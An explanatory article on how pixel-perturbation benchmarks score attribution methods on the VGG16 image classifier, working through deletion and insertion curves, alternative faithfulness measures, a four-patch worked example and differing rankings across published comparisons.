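# How reliable are pixel-perturbation benchmarks for comparing attribution methods on VGG16?

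## What is being compared, and why on VGG16?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "basketball" or "flat-coated retriever". Attribution methods try to show which parts of the picture produced a given score. For one image and one class, an attribution method computes a number for every pixel that is meant to measure how much the pixel contributed to that class's score. The full set of numbers is called an attribution map, and people usually view it as a heatmap laid over the picture.

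Many such methods exist, and they disagree. When Alber (2019) ran a range of them on the same photographs and the same network in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, the maps differed in how sparse they were and in which regions they highlighted. To tell good maps from bad ones, researchers usually use a perturbation benchmark. It sorts the pixels by their attribution, overwrites them in that order, and records how quickly the network's score for the class falls. A quick fall counts in favour of the method. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of test the most commonly used one. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) still describes deletion curves, and insertion curves that put pixels back instead of removing them, as a common way to judge a map.

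A good share of the published comparisons ran on a single network, VGG16.

### The network

Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, studied how a network's depth affects its accuracy. They trained a family of classifiers that share one design and range from 11 to 19 layers. The networks are named after the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford, where they were developed. VGG16 has 16 layers with learned weights, 13 convolutional layers followed by 3 dense ones.

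Each convolutional layer in VGG16 slides 3×3 filters over its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. A rectifier (ReLU) then sets negative responses to zero. Five max-pooling steps each halve the height and width by keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 block, so a 224×224 colour image shrinks to a 7×7 grid of features, which the dense layers then combine. The last dense layer has 1,000 outputs, one for each class in the ImageNet competition, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. The network has 138 million parameters and was trained on 1.3 million photographs.

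Each layer in VGG16 takes its input only from the layer just before it. Later networks such as ResNet-50 add skip connections, which carry a signal past several layers and then merge it back in. VGG16's lack of skip connections was convenient for attribution research, although it is a weakness for classification.

VGG16 is popular partly because trained copies are easy to get. Simonyan and Zisserman released their two best models, and standard packages such as torchvision offer pretrained weights, so a group can run a comparison without training a classifier. VGG16 also works with more attribution software. Some attribution methods need their own backward rule for every type of layer, and for years many implementations covered only networks whose layers form a simple chain, as VGG16's do. Schulz and colleagues tested on both VGG16 and ResNet-50, but they report no ResNet-50 results for two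 methods because their code for those methods could not handle skip connections.

This was mostly a matter of programming effort. Alber, who used VGG16 as his worked example, showed that in 2019 the software library iNNvestigate could already apply such rules to several networks with merge layers. It is still ambiguous how to treat batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside many newer networks. Such a layer can count as one linear step or two, or be fused with the convolution next to it. Alber left open how much that choice changes the resulting map. The original VGG16 has no batch normalisation layers, so the choice doesn't arise.

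Researchers still use VGG16, but alongside more networks than before. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, tested on VGG16, ResNet18 and InceptionV3. Other recent work has moved to vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate them through attention. *Learn to Rank* (2026) compares attribution methods on two vision transformers, and *DAVE* (2026) proposes a method built for them. Three papers are a small sample, but they suggest that a ranking from VGG16 alone now provides little information about the networks many researchers want to explain.

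### The methods

The simplest attribution map is the gradient, also called a saliency map, which is the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. It measures how much a tiny change in the pixel would move the score. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, point out that this doesn't explain what produced the score. A gradient shows what would make a car look more or less like a car to the classifier, which may not be what made the classifier recognize it as a car. Gradients are also noisy. In their review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) fed VGG16 consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, and the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score did.

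Several methods start from the gradient and try to improve on it:

- Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. A pixel then needs both a value away from zero and some influence on the score. Since VGG16 subtracts the average training colour from every pixel, "zero" here means a pixel of average colour.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over a series of images that fade from a baseline, typically black, to the real picture, then multiplies by the difference between picture and baseline. The attributions add up exactly to the difference between the two scores. The baseline is a free choice, however, and Alber found that the map for one photograph changed considerably as he moved the baseline from black through grey to white.
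- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added. The amount of noise is again up to the user, as is the treatment of negative values, and both visibly alter the result.
- Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but applies an extra rectifier each time the signal passes backwards through a ReLU, so that only positive signals get through. The pictures look crisp.
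- Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer. It weights that layer's feature channels by how strongly the class score depends on them, adds them up, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. In VGG16 this layer has 14×14 positions, so each one stands for a block of 16×16 pixels and the map is coarse.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score, rather than a gradient, back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its share of the score, called its relevance R, among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays constant from layer to layer. If a_i is the activation of neuron i and w_ij its weight into neuron j, the basic rule is R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj) · R_j. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*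 as a set of constraints that several algorithms can satisfy, so "LRP" in a ranking may mean any of several rules. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) note in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* that in networks made of ReLU and max-pooling layers, such as VGG16, the basic rule gives the same map as gradient times input, one of the methods above.

The same paper introduces PatternAttribution and motivates it with a toy example. Suppose a model has two inputs, y + ε and ε, where y is the quantity to predict and ε is a disturbance. The best linear model subtracts the second input from the first and recovers y. Its gradient is (1, −1), which gives both inputs weights of equal size, even though the second holds no information about y. PatternAttribution uses training data to estimate, for each neuron, the direction in which the input varies with the output, and multiplies the weights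 by that direction during the backward pass. In the toy example, this attributes the output entirely to the first input. The directions must be estimated separately for each network. Kindermans and colleagues estimated them for VGG16, and Schulz and colleagues later reused their values.

The remaining methods interfere with the network's forward pass. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and takes the drop in the score as that patch's importance. A perturbation benchmark does nearly the same thing, but it keeps earlier deletions in place as it makes more. Shapley value sampling accounts for how the effect of removing a patch depends on what else is still visible. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, averages the effect over all possible sets of other features. An image has far too many such sets to evaluate, so the method uses a random sample of them.

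The information bottleneck method (IBA), from Schulz and colleagues, injects noise into an intermediate layer. A mask with values between 0 and 1 sets how much of the original signal is kept at each position. A value of 1 keeps all of it, and a value of 0 replaces it with noise of the same mean and variance. For each image, the method adjusts the mask to let through as little information as possible while the network still recognises the class. The attribution is the information that gets through, measured in bits. Schulz and colleagues tuned IBA's settings by searching for the best result on a perturbation benchmark but ran the competing methods with the settings their inventors had suggested, which matters for any ranking that includes IBA.

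### Faithfulness and plausibility

There is no ground truth for checking the maps these methods produce. Schulz and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a locomotive where the map highlights the rails. The network may recognise trains by their tracks, or the map may be wrong. We can't tell which by inspecting the map, or by comparing it with a hand-drawn outline of the train, because the outline shows where the train is and not what the network relied on.

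This is why researchers distinguish faithfulness, how well an explanation reflects what the network uses, from plausibility, how sensible the explanation looks to people. Samek and colleagues stated in 2015 that a heatmap represents what the classifier uses and need not match human intuition or even highlight the object.

Alber computed LRP maps for VGG16 on the whole ImageNet validation set and compared the attribution inside and outside the box that marks each object. The class with the smallest share inside the box was "basketball". On correctly classified pictures, the maps highlighted the scene around the ball, and when one picture showed a basketball with no game around it, the network classified it as a ping-pong ball. Anyone judging these maps by plausibility would rate them poorly, yet they may well be accurate. Alber presents this as a suspicion. The ping-pong error is still useful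 evidence because it shows the network's behaviour whether or not the maps are accurate, though it comes from a single image.

The opposite error can also occur, when a map neatly covers the object but the network relies on something else. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a paper on recognising crop diseases from leaf photographs, states that a plausible-looking map "is not itself evidence of faithfulness".

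Mathematical guarantees do not settle whether an attribution reflects what the network uses. Kim and colleagues prove that their variant of Integrated Gradients follows a path from baseline to image that is optimal in the least-squares sense, but they state that whether such a path gives more faithful attributions is an empirical question. Part of the difficulty is that "what the network uses" is ambiguous. In the two-input example, the model uses the second input to cancel the disturbance, but whether that input should be given any credit for the prediction depends on what one wants to know. Similarly, a region to which IBA assigns zero bits is unnecessary for the decision, but the undisturbed network might still use it.

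### Deleting what the map ranks highest

Bach and colleagues proposed a way to get some evidence about a map's accuracy without knowing in advance which pixels matter. If the map is right, changing the pixels it scores highest should weaken the prediction, and changing pixels with scores near zero should not. They tried this on about 2,000 test images of threes and fours from MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits in which nearly every pixel is black or white. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so they could "flip" a pixel by reversing its sign. Flipping the pixels that LRP scored highest made the score for the correct digit fall sharply, while flipping those with LRP scores closest to zero lowered it only slowly.

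Some of the most important pixels were blank. The empty space on the left of a 3 distinguishes it from an 8, and flipping the highest-scoring pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8. Grading the scores against an outline of the digit would have counted those blank pixels as mistakes.

Bach and colleagues called their analysis semi-quantitative and admitted that using digits mildly favoured their method. They also saw a difficulty with photographs, because a colour pixel has millions of possible replacements rather than the one obvious alternative to a black-or-white pixel. They wrote that a grey box may hide a flower well but do little to hide a grey road or a koala's fur.

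Samek and colleagues extended the test to colour images. They divided each picture into 9×9-pixel regions and replaced them with random values, starting with the region ranked highest in the map. They called this order "most relevant first" (MoRF). After 100 regions, 15.7% of the picture had been replaced. They used 5,040 images from each of three photograph collections and compared LRP, the gradient and deconvolution (a relative of Guided Backpropagation) with a random order. LRP scored best on all three collections. All five authors had also worked on the paper that introduced LRP. They argued that the test does not favour their method because it does not depend on LRP's rule of keeping the total relevance constant.

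The random order was a useful baseline, since the gradient did worse than it on one of the three collections. A similar result still appears in *AgroVisNet*, where deleting pixels at random lowered the score faster than deleting them in the order given by either of two Grad-CAM-type maps. The paper attributes this to leaves that fill most of the frame and carry evidence throughout.

Samek and colleagues used older networks than VGG16. Kindermans and colleagues applied the procedure to VGG16 in 2017 with the same 9×9 patches and 100 steps, but they filled each patch with its own average colour instead of random values.

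## How does a perturbation benchmark turn an ordering into a score?

In 2015, Samek and colleagues ran a test that reduces each attribution map to a single number, and Kindermans and colleagues then applied it to VGG16. Later papers kept the general procedure but changed many details, including the formula for that number.

### The procedure

For one image and one attribution map, the benchmark works like this:

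1. Run the network on the unaltered image, pick the class to follow (usually the one with the highest score), and record its score.
2. Cut the image into patches. A 224×224 input to VGG16 gives 784 patches of 8×8 pixels, or 256 patches of 14×14.
3. Add up the attributions inside each patch.
4. Sort the patches by these sums, from highest to lowest. The result is the importance ordering.
5. Overwrite the first patch, run the network on the altered image, and record the score of the same class.
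6. Overwrite the next patch as well, without restoring the first, and record the score again. Continue until no patches are left or the test reaches a fixed number of steps.

The recorded scores form a curve that starts at the original score and usually falls. Averaging the curves over many images gives one curve per attribution method.

Let x₀ be the original image and rₖ the kth patch in the ordering. The image after k steps is xₖ = g(xₖ₋₁, rₖ), where g overwrites patch rₖ. Each image is built from the previous one, so the fall in the score at any step depends on which patches have already been overwritten.

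The test needs no labelled images when it follows the predicted class, but it takes a lot of computing because every step requires another run of the network. Samek and colleagues repeated each test 10 times to even out the effect of their random replacement values, for a total of about five million network runs per ordering. They reported that two such configurations took roughly 36 hours on a 20-core workstation.

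The steps above describe MoRF removal. Reversing the ordering gives the least-relevant-first version (LeRF), where the score should stay high for as long as possible if the map is good. Schulz and colleagues used both directions. They argued that a patch can disrupt a network's output without containing meaningful information, so a steep MoRF curve is not enough. The LeRF curve also shows whether the remaining patches are sufficient for the classification.

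### Reducing the curve to a number

Samek and colleagues summarised the MoRF curve by the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = 1/(L+1) · Σₖ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], with k running from 0 to L, averaged over all images.

Here f is the score of the chosen class and L is the number of removal steps. Each term in the sum is the drop in f after k steps, so AOPC is the average drop. A high AOPC is good for MoRF removal. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) also applied the formula to LeRF removal, where a low AOPC is good.

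*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two scores, deletion and insertion. Deletion sets pixels to zero in rank order, highest first, a fixed number at a time, until the whole image is zero. If p(u) is the probability of the class after removing a fraction u of the pixels, the deletion score is the area under that curve, ∫ p(u) du from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order. Its score is the area under the resulting probability curve, and higher is better.

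Petsiuk and colleagues restore pixels onto a blurred image because, on a plain canvas, the shape of the restored region could itself suggest a class. An oval region might look like a balloon, for instance. Blurring reduces this problem because it leaves no sharp edges. They don't use blurring for deletion because blurring a small region removes too little, and a good classifier can often fill in the missing detail from the surroundings.

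Some of these scores are closely related. AOPC equals the original score minus the average height of the MoRF curve, and the original score is the same for every attribution method. AOPC and the average height therefore rank methods identically if the images, patches, replacement rule and number of steps are the same. Restoring the highest-ranked patches first produces the same images, in reverse order, as removing the lowest-ranked patches first, so insertion and LeRF give the same area if they use the same replacement rule. *RISE* uses different rules for insertion and deletion, so its insertion score contains information that a LeRF version of its deletion test would not.

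Schulz and colleagues combined both directions into the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves. They first rescale the class probability p:

s = (p − b) / (t − b)

In this formula, t is the network's average top probability on unaltered images and b is its average output on fully degraded ones. The final score is the area under the LeRF curve minus the area under the MoRF curve. Higher scores are better. A random ordering scores zero on average because its reverse is also random. The rescaling doesn't change the ranking on any one network, but it makes scores easier to compare between networks.

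Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, use the same difference without the rescaling and call it the symmetric relevance gain. They derive it by adding two gains measured against the random baseline. The MoRF gain is how far the MoRF area lies below the baseline, and the LeRF gain is how far the LeRF area lies above it, so the baseline cancels out in the sum. For probabilities between 0 and 1, the MoRF gain cannot exceed the baseline and the LeRF gain cannot exceed one minus the baseline. The maximum of either gain alone therefore depends on how damaging random removal is, while the maximum of their sum is always one.

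It is easy to mix up whether a high or a low score is good. Blücher and colleagues label the MoRF area "higher better" in one formula and treat a lower area as better in the next.

### What the user has to choose

The name of a score settles only part of the procedure. Before running the benchmark, someone has to decide on all of the following:

- The network and the images. Blücher and colleagues count the network's training as part of this choice, because it affects how the network responds to overwritten patches.
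- The size and shape of the patches. Tomsett and colleagues removed single pixels because larger regions involve an assumption about the scale of the features. Their images were only 32×32, so one pixel covered about 0.1% of the picture, not far from the 0.16% that a 9×9 patch covers in a 224×224 image. Blücher and colleagues also tried irregular segments that follow the contents of the picture.
- How to turn pixel attributions into a patch value. Schulz and colleagues take the sum and Blücher and colleagues the average. For patches of equal size the ordering is the same, but with irregular segments the sum favours large ones. The user must also decide whether to take absolute values first, and what to do about ties.
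- The replacement rule. Options include black, a mean colour, blur, random noise and an inpainted guess. Samek and colleagues chose uniformly random values because they considered a region relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. A random rule also requires a number of repetitions.
- The number of patches to remove per step and the point at which to stop. If the test stops early, the order of the patches it never reaches has no effect on a MoRF score.
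- The output to record. It can be a probability or a logit (the raw score before the softmax), and it can belong to the predicted class or the labelled one.
- The direction of removal and the formula for the final number.

Tomsett and colleagues found little consistency in how papers calculate such scores. Because these choices can change the result, *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) recommends running faithfulness tests with several replacement values.

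### An example with four patches

As a worked example, suppose a classifier scores an image made of four patches, A, B, C and D. The class score starts at 0.1. It gains 0.6 if at least one of A and B is present, and 0.2 if C is present. D has no effect, and the full image scores 0.9.

Occlusion, which removes one patch at a time, gives one reasonable explanation. Removing A alone changes nothing because B is still there, and vice versa. The attributions are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.

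Another comes from Shapley values. A patch's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when the patches are added to an empty image in every possible order. A adds 0.6 in the half of the orders where it comes before B and nothing in the rest, so its Shapley value is 0.3. B's is also 0.3, C's is 0.2 and D's is 0.

The Shapley values give the ordering A, B, C, D, with the tie between A and B broken alphabetically. Occlusion puts C first, and breaking its three-way tie alphabetically gives C, A, B, D. The benchmark then produces these curves:

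| Explanation and direction | Removal order | Score after 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 removals | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, MoRF | A, B, C, D | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.46 |
| Occlusion, MoRF | C, A, B, D | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Shapley, LeRF | D, C, B, A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.66 |
| Occlusion, LeRF | D, B, A, C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.62 |

Averaging over all 24 possible orders gives a random baseline of 0.60, which both explanations beat in both directions. The Shapley ordering scores better than the occlusion ordering in every comparison. Its AOPC is 0.44, compared with 0.40 for occlusion, and the area between its curves, taken as the difference between their means, is 0.20, compared with 0.12.

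Yet both explanations are correct. Occlusion shows that the classifier can do without A or without B, and the Shapley values show that A and B together account for 0.6 of the score. The Shapley ordering does better because the benchmark keeps earlier deletions in place, so A and B are soon both deleted.

The result also depends on when the test stops and how ties are broken. If the test stopped after one removal, occlusion would win, because removing C lowers the score at once and removing A does not. The tie-breaking favored occlusion. Its attributions for A, B and D are all zero, so C, D, A, B is an equally valid ordering, with a MoRF mean of 0.62, which is worse than random.

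No single ordering is best in both directions either. Removing the patches in the order D, A, C, B gives the highest possible LeRF mean, 0.70, because it discards one of the two interchangeable patches early and keeps the other until the end. Reversing that order gives a MoRF mean of 0.54, which is much worse than the Shapley ordering's 0.46, since lower is better for MoRF. Blücher and colleagues cite a proof that the two directions share an optimum when the model is additive, meaning that each feature contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others. This model is not additive because of its "A or B" term.

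### What sorting and summing discard

The benchmark uses the attributions only to sort the patches, so their values can be badly wrong without affecting the score, as long as their order is right. The Shapley values 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 give a MoRF mean of 0.46. The values 100, 3, 2 and 1 would give the same score, even though they attribute nearly the whole decision to A. So would a map that gave D a value of −5, which would mean that D counts heavily against the class.

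Summing discards detail within each patch. The sum of an 8×8 patch is the same whether the attribution is all in one pixel or spread equally over all 64. Positive and negative values can also cancel, so a patch with an attribution of +1 in half its pixels and −1 in the other half ranks the same as a patch with zero attribution everywhere. Summing can remove much more detail from a noisy gradient map than from Grad-CAM's map, which is already coarse.

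### Measures that use the values

Another family of tests checks whether the sizes of the attributions match the sizes of the drops. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced one called Sensitivity-n. It takes completeness, the summing property of Integrated Gradients, and extends it from the whole image to sets of n pixels. As Schulz and colleagues write it, the measure is the Pearson correlation

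corr( Σ Rᵢ over the pixels i in T, S(x) − S(x with the pixels in T set to zero) ),

where Rᵢ is the attribution of pixel i, S is the logit of the class, and T is a random set of n pixels. The correlation runs over many such sets for the same image, followed by an average over images. High is good, and 1 is the maximum.

The faithfulness correlation in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) has almost the same definition. It draws random sets of a fixed size and correlates their summed attributions with the change in output, but it does not specify the replacement value. Tomsett and colleagues examined an earlier measure by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, also called faithfulness, which perturbs one pixel at a time and restores it before moving to the next.

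These measures can reverse the verdict of the deletion test. For the four-patch image, going through every set of each size gives the following correlations:

| Patches removed together | Shapley values | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.94 | −0.33 |

Occlusion scores perfectly for single patches because its attributions are, by definition, the drops from removing single patches. On real networks, Schulz and colleagues also found that occlusion with 8×8 patches scored perfectly for small n when they measured Sensitivity-n with 8×8 tiles. Tile size also affected how well the measure separated the methods. With single-pixel masking, all methods scored within the lowest tenth of the scale, whereas 8×8 tiles spread the scores over about 30% of it.

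Correlation still ignores the overall scale, since multiplying every attribution by ten leaves it unchanged. Infidelity, a measure by Yeh and colleagues, doesn't. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write it as the average of

( φᵀI − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

over random perturbations I. The term φᵀI is the change in the score s that the attributions φ predict, and the bracket is the change that actually occurs. Low is good. If we treat each patch in the example as a feature that is either present or absent, the two explanations tie at 0.06 when the perturbation removes two patches.

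Some measures ignore the values but use only one point on the curve. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) divides faithfulness measures into those that test a fixed set of features and those that sweep over many sets. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores of the first kind for text. Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing the k highest-ranked features, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those k features, and lower is better. For an image, comprehensiveness is the classification drop at one step of the MoRF curve, and sufficiency is the drop at one step of the LeRF curve.

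With k = 2, the top patches are A and B for the Shapley ordering and C and A for the occlusion ordering. Shapley does better on comprehensiveness, with 0.6 against 0.2 for occlusion. Occlusion does better on sufficiency, with 0 against 0.2 for Shapley, because C and A alone preserve the full score of 0.9. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each contradict either of the others in this way. They conclude that the purpose of the explanation has to justify the choice of measure, which is not a neutral technical decision. A user has reason to choose sufficiency to learn which patches are enough to preserve the classification, and comprehensiveness to learn which patches are necessary for it.

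## How do attribution methods rank on VGG16?

Two groups can both report a deletion test on VGG16 and mean quite different things, because a benchmark leaves so many choices open. Of the papers introduced above, four use such a test to compare attribution methods on VGG16. They are by Kindermans and colleagues (2017), Petsiuk and colleagues (2018), Schulz and colleagues (2020), and Samek and colleagues (2020), the last of which is a review. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) report a fifth comparison in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*. They wanted to split heatmaps into separate visual concepts and ran the test to decide which attribution method to build on.

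No two of these papers used the same test:

| Comparison | Removes | Fills the gap with | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindermans and colleagues | 9×9 patches, the first 100 (about 16% of the image) | the patch's mean colour | MoRF curve of the probability |
| Petsiuk and colleagues | pixels, until none are left | zeros (deletion); insertion starts from a blurred copy | areas under the deletion and insertion curves |
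| Schulz and colleagues | all 8×8 or all 14×14 tiles | a constant value | area between the LeRF and MoRF curves |
| Samek and colleagues, 2020 review | pixels | a simple inpainted guess | MoRF curve of the class output |
| Chormai and colleagues | all 16×16 patches | an inpainted guess from neighbouring pixels | area under the MoRF curve of the class output |

Scores from different tests can't be compared with each other, but the tests' rankings can be compared for the few methods that appear in more than one paper.

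### The longest list

Schulz and colleagues tested the most methods, on the full ImageNet validation set. Higher is better in their results:

| Method | 8×8 tiles | 14×14 tiles |
|---|---|---|
| IBA, β = 10/k | 0.582 | 0.585 |
| IBA, β = 1/k | 0.581 | 0.583 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.555 | 0.576 |
| IBA, β = 100/k | 0.542 | 0.545 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.510 | 0.517 |
| IBA, readout version | 0.490 | 0.536 |
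| LRP, positive contributions only | 0.471 | 0.486 |
| LRP, second rule | 0.462 | 0.467 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.460 | 0.493 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.440 | 0.457 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.438 | 0.455 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.420 | 0.453 |
| Occlusion with 14×14 patches | 0.402 | 0.404 |
| Saliency (gradient without its sign) | 0.326 | 0.362 |
| Occlusion with 8×8 patches | 0.267 | 0.258 |
| Gradient with its sign | 0.001 | 0.005 |
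| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Guided Grad-CAM combines the maps of Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. In IBA, β sets how heavily the method penalises information that gets through the noise, and k is the size of the layer that receives the noise. The readout version trains a second network to predict the mask, instead of fitting a new mask to each image.

The top and bottom of the list are well separated, but seven rows in the middle lie between 0.402 and 0.471, close enough that changing the tile size reorders them. Both versions of LRP rank above Guided Backpropagation with 8×8 tiles but below it with 14×14 tiles. The finely detailed maps gain most from larger tiles. Saliency improves by 0.036 and Integrated Gradients by 0.033, while Grad-CAM improves by only 0.007. This is probably because summing over a larger tile averages out more of the pixel-level noise, which Grad-CAM's coarse map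 doesn't have.

A place in this middle group is therefore weak evidence about a method. Guided Backpropagation scores above PatternAttribution and Integrated Gradients here, even though its maps stay similar when many of the network's weights are randomised.

The signed gradient scores 0.001, but a score near zero on this measure doesn't have to mean that a map contains as little information as a random one. The gradient's sign shows only whether making a pixel brighter would raise the class score, and a dark nose on a dog may be important because it is dark. The most positive and the most negative tiles may both be places where the network is sensitive. Removing either kind first would then do similar damage, so the MoRF and LeRF curves would nearly coincide and the area between them would be close to zero. Dropping the sign raises the score to 0.326, which fits this explanation.

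### The search for IBA's settings

IBA's first place calls for some caution because Schulz and colleagues tuned its settings on this same score. Their grid covers six learning rates, seven values of β, six numbers of iterations, four batch sizes and three amounts of smoothing, which gives 3,024 possible combinations. They did not tune the other methods, although they tested LRP with two rules and occlusion with two patch sizes.

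Tuning a method on a perturbation benchmark is a problem when the same score is then used to compare it with untuned methods. The tuning itself is reasonable. Alber describes the test as an alternative to choosing settings by eye, which he suspects is prone to confirmation bias.

With 8×8 tiles, IBA's score varies by 0.040 across the three published values of β. Its lead over Guided Grad-CAM is only 0.027 with those tiles and 0.009 with the larger ones, so it would have come second with β = 100/k. But there are reasons to reject that value without looking at the benchmark. On ResNet-50, it let so little information through that the network recognised only 43% of the images, compared with 98% at 10/k. Moving β from 10/k to 1/k barely lowers IBA's score on VGG16.

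IBA leads LRP by 0.111 with 8×8 tiles, far more than these values of β could explain. The order of IBA and Guided Grad-CAM is much less certain, since Guided Grad-CAM led by 0.004 on ResNet-50 with 14×14 tiles.

There is also some support from measures that were not used for tuning. IBA had the highest Sensitivity-n on VGG16 when the test masked more than about 2,000 pixels, and it came first on a bounding-box test. A cleaner comparison would tune every method with equal effort on one set of images and then score them all on another. Guided Grad-CAM has few settings to tune, but occlusion could gain a lot. Going from 8×8 to 14×14 patches raised occlusion's score by 0.135, as much as the gap between Integrated Gradients and Guided Grad-CAM.

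### LRP is more than one method

PatternAttribution ranks in the middle of the list above, behind LRP. Three years earlier, Kindermans and colleagues had found it far ahead of LRP on the same architecture.

Their test compared four ways of deciding which part of a neuron's input is signal and which part is disturbance:

- Basic LRP treats the whole input as signal.
- A weight-based version assumes that the signal lies along the neuron's weights. Kindermans and colleagues argue that Guided Backpropagation makes this assumption implicitly.
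- A linear version learns one signal direction per neuron from the training images.
- PatternAttribution learns two directions per neuron, one for inputs that activate it and one for inputs that don't.

PatternAttribution's curve fell fastest by a large margin. Basic LRP came next, slightly ahead of the weight-based version, and the linear version did worse than both. Removing patches in random order lowered the probability most slowly. The test did not include Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation itself.

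The linear version's poor result is surprising given another experiment in the same paper. For every neuron in VGG16, Kindermans and colleagues measured how much information about the neuron's output remained in the part of the input that each version discards. A good version should leave little behind. By that measure, the linear version did much better than the weight-based one, and it was about as good as PatternAttribution in all but one of the convolutional layers. Yet it did worse than the weight-based version on the deletion test. One possible reason is that it did poorly in the dense layers. A backward pass goes through those layers first, so errors there could spoil everything that follows, though this is only a guess. The two experiments clearly rank the versions differently, although PatternAttribution came first in both.

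So why did PatternAttribution lose to LRP in 2020? The most likely explanation is that "LRP" had changed. Kindermans and colleagues used the basic rule, which on VGG16 amounts to gradient times input. Schulz and colleagues used a rule that passes relevance back only along positive contributions. Chormai and colleagues used a third rule, LRP-γ, which lies between the two:

R_i = Σ_j [ a_i (w_ij + γ w_ij⁺) / Σ_k a_k (w_kj + γ w_kj⁺) ] · R_j

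Here w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. Setting γ to zero gives the basic rule. As γ grows, negative weights matter less, and in the limit only positive contributions remain. Chormai and colleagues set γ to 0.5 in the two convolutional blocks nearest the image, 0.25 in the third, 0.1 in the fourth, and zero in the last block and the dense layers. Alber also used different rules for the dense and convolutional layers in his VGG16 example.

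The results of Chormai and colleagues show how much the choice of rule can matter, because they tested gradient times input and LRP-γ side by side. They did so with two sets of trained weights for VGG16, one from torchvision and one from NetDissect, a project that matches neurons to visual concepts. Lower is better here:

| Method | Torchvision weights | NetDissect weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 4.91 | 4.64 |
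| LRP-γ | 5.78 | 4.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6.18 | 6.23 |
| Gradient times input | 7.08 | 6.24 |
| Random | 8.32 | 7.85 |

With the torchvision weights, gradient times input improves on the random ordering by 1.24, and LRP-γ improves on it by 2.54. Replacing LRP's basic rule with LRP-γ therefore roughly doubles its advantage over random. PatternAttribution's large margin in 2017 was over the weaker basic rule.

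Other differences may have contributed. Kindermans and colleagues stopped after removing about 16% of the image and used only MoRF removal, while Schulz and colleagues removed the whole image and weighted MoRF and LeRF equally. Schulz and colleagues also used VGG16 weights from torchvision but reused signal directions from a pretrained VGG16 in a different software framework. They don't say whether the weights and directions belonged to the same trained network. If they didn't, PatternAttribution was at a disadvantage.

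### Integrated Gradients against LRP

The most common comparison is between Integrated Gradients and LRP. When the score covers the whole removal process, LRP does better with both tile sizes in Schulz and colleagues' results and with both sets of weights in Chormai and colleagues' results.

LRP's lead over Integrated Gradients is 0.40 with the torchvision weights and 1.32 with the NetDissect weights, about three times as large, even though the two networks have the same architecture. The error bars for these methods are at most 0.06, so the difference is unlikely to be noise from the choice of images. Both methods contribute to it. As a share of the random score, LRP's area falls from 69% with the torchvision weights to 63% with NetDissect's, while the area for Integrated Gradients rises from 74% to 79%.

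Integrated Gradients' lead over gradient times input also nearly disappears, falling from 0.90 with the torchvision weights to 0.01 with the NetDissect weights. Testing only one of these networks would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from testing only the other about whether averaging the gradient along a path is worth the extra computation. Chormai and colleagues don't explain the difference. "VGG16" is not a complete description of the network in a benchmark, since the trained weights can change the result as much as the choice of method does.

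The 2020 review by Samek and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with LRP and occlusion on VGG16. The curve for Integrated Gradients initially fell fastest by far, but then leveled off, while the other two kept falling until no evidence for the class was left. In one example, a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog lost most of its score after 10% of the removal but looked almost intact. Samek and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the method found the pixels to which the network is most sensitive, but not the full pattern the network relies on.

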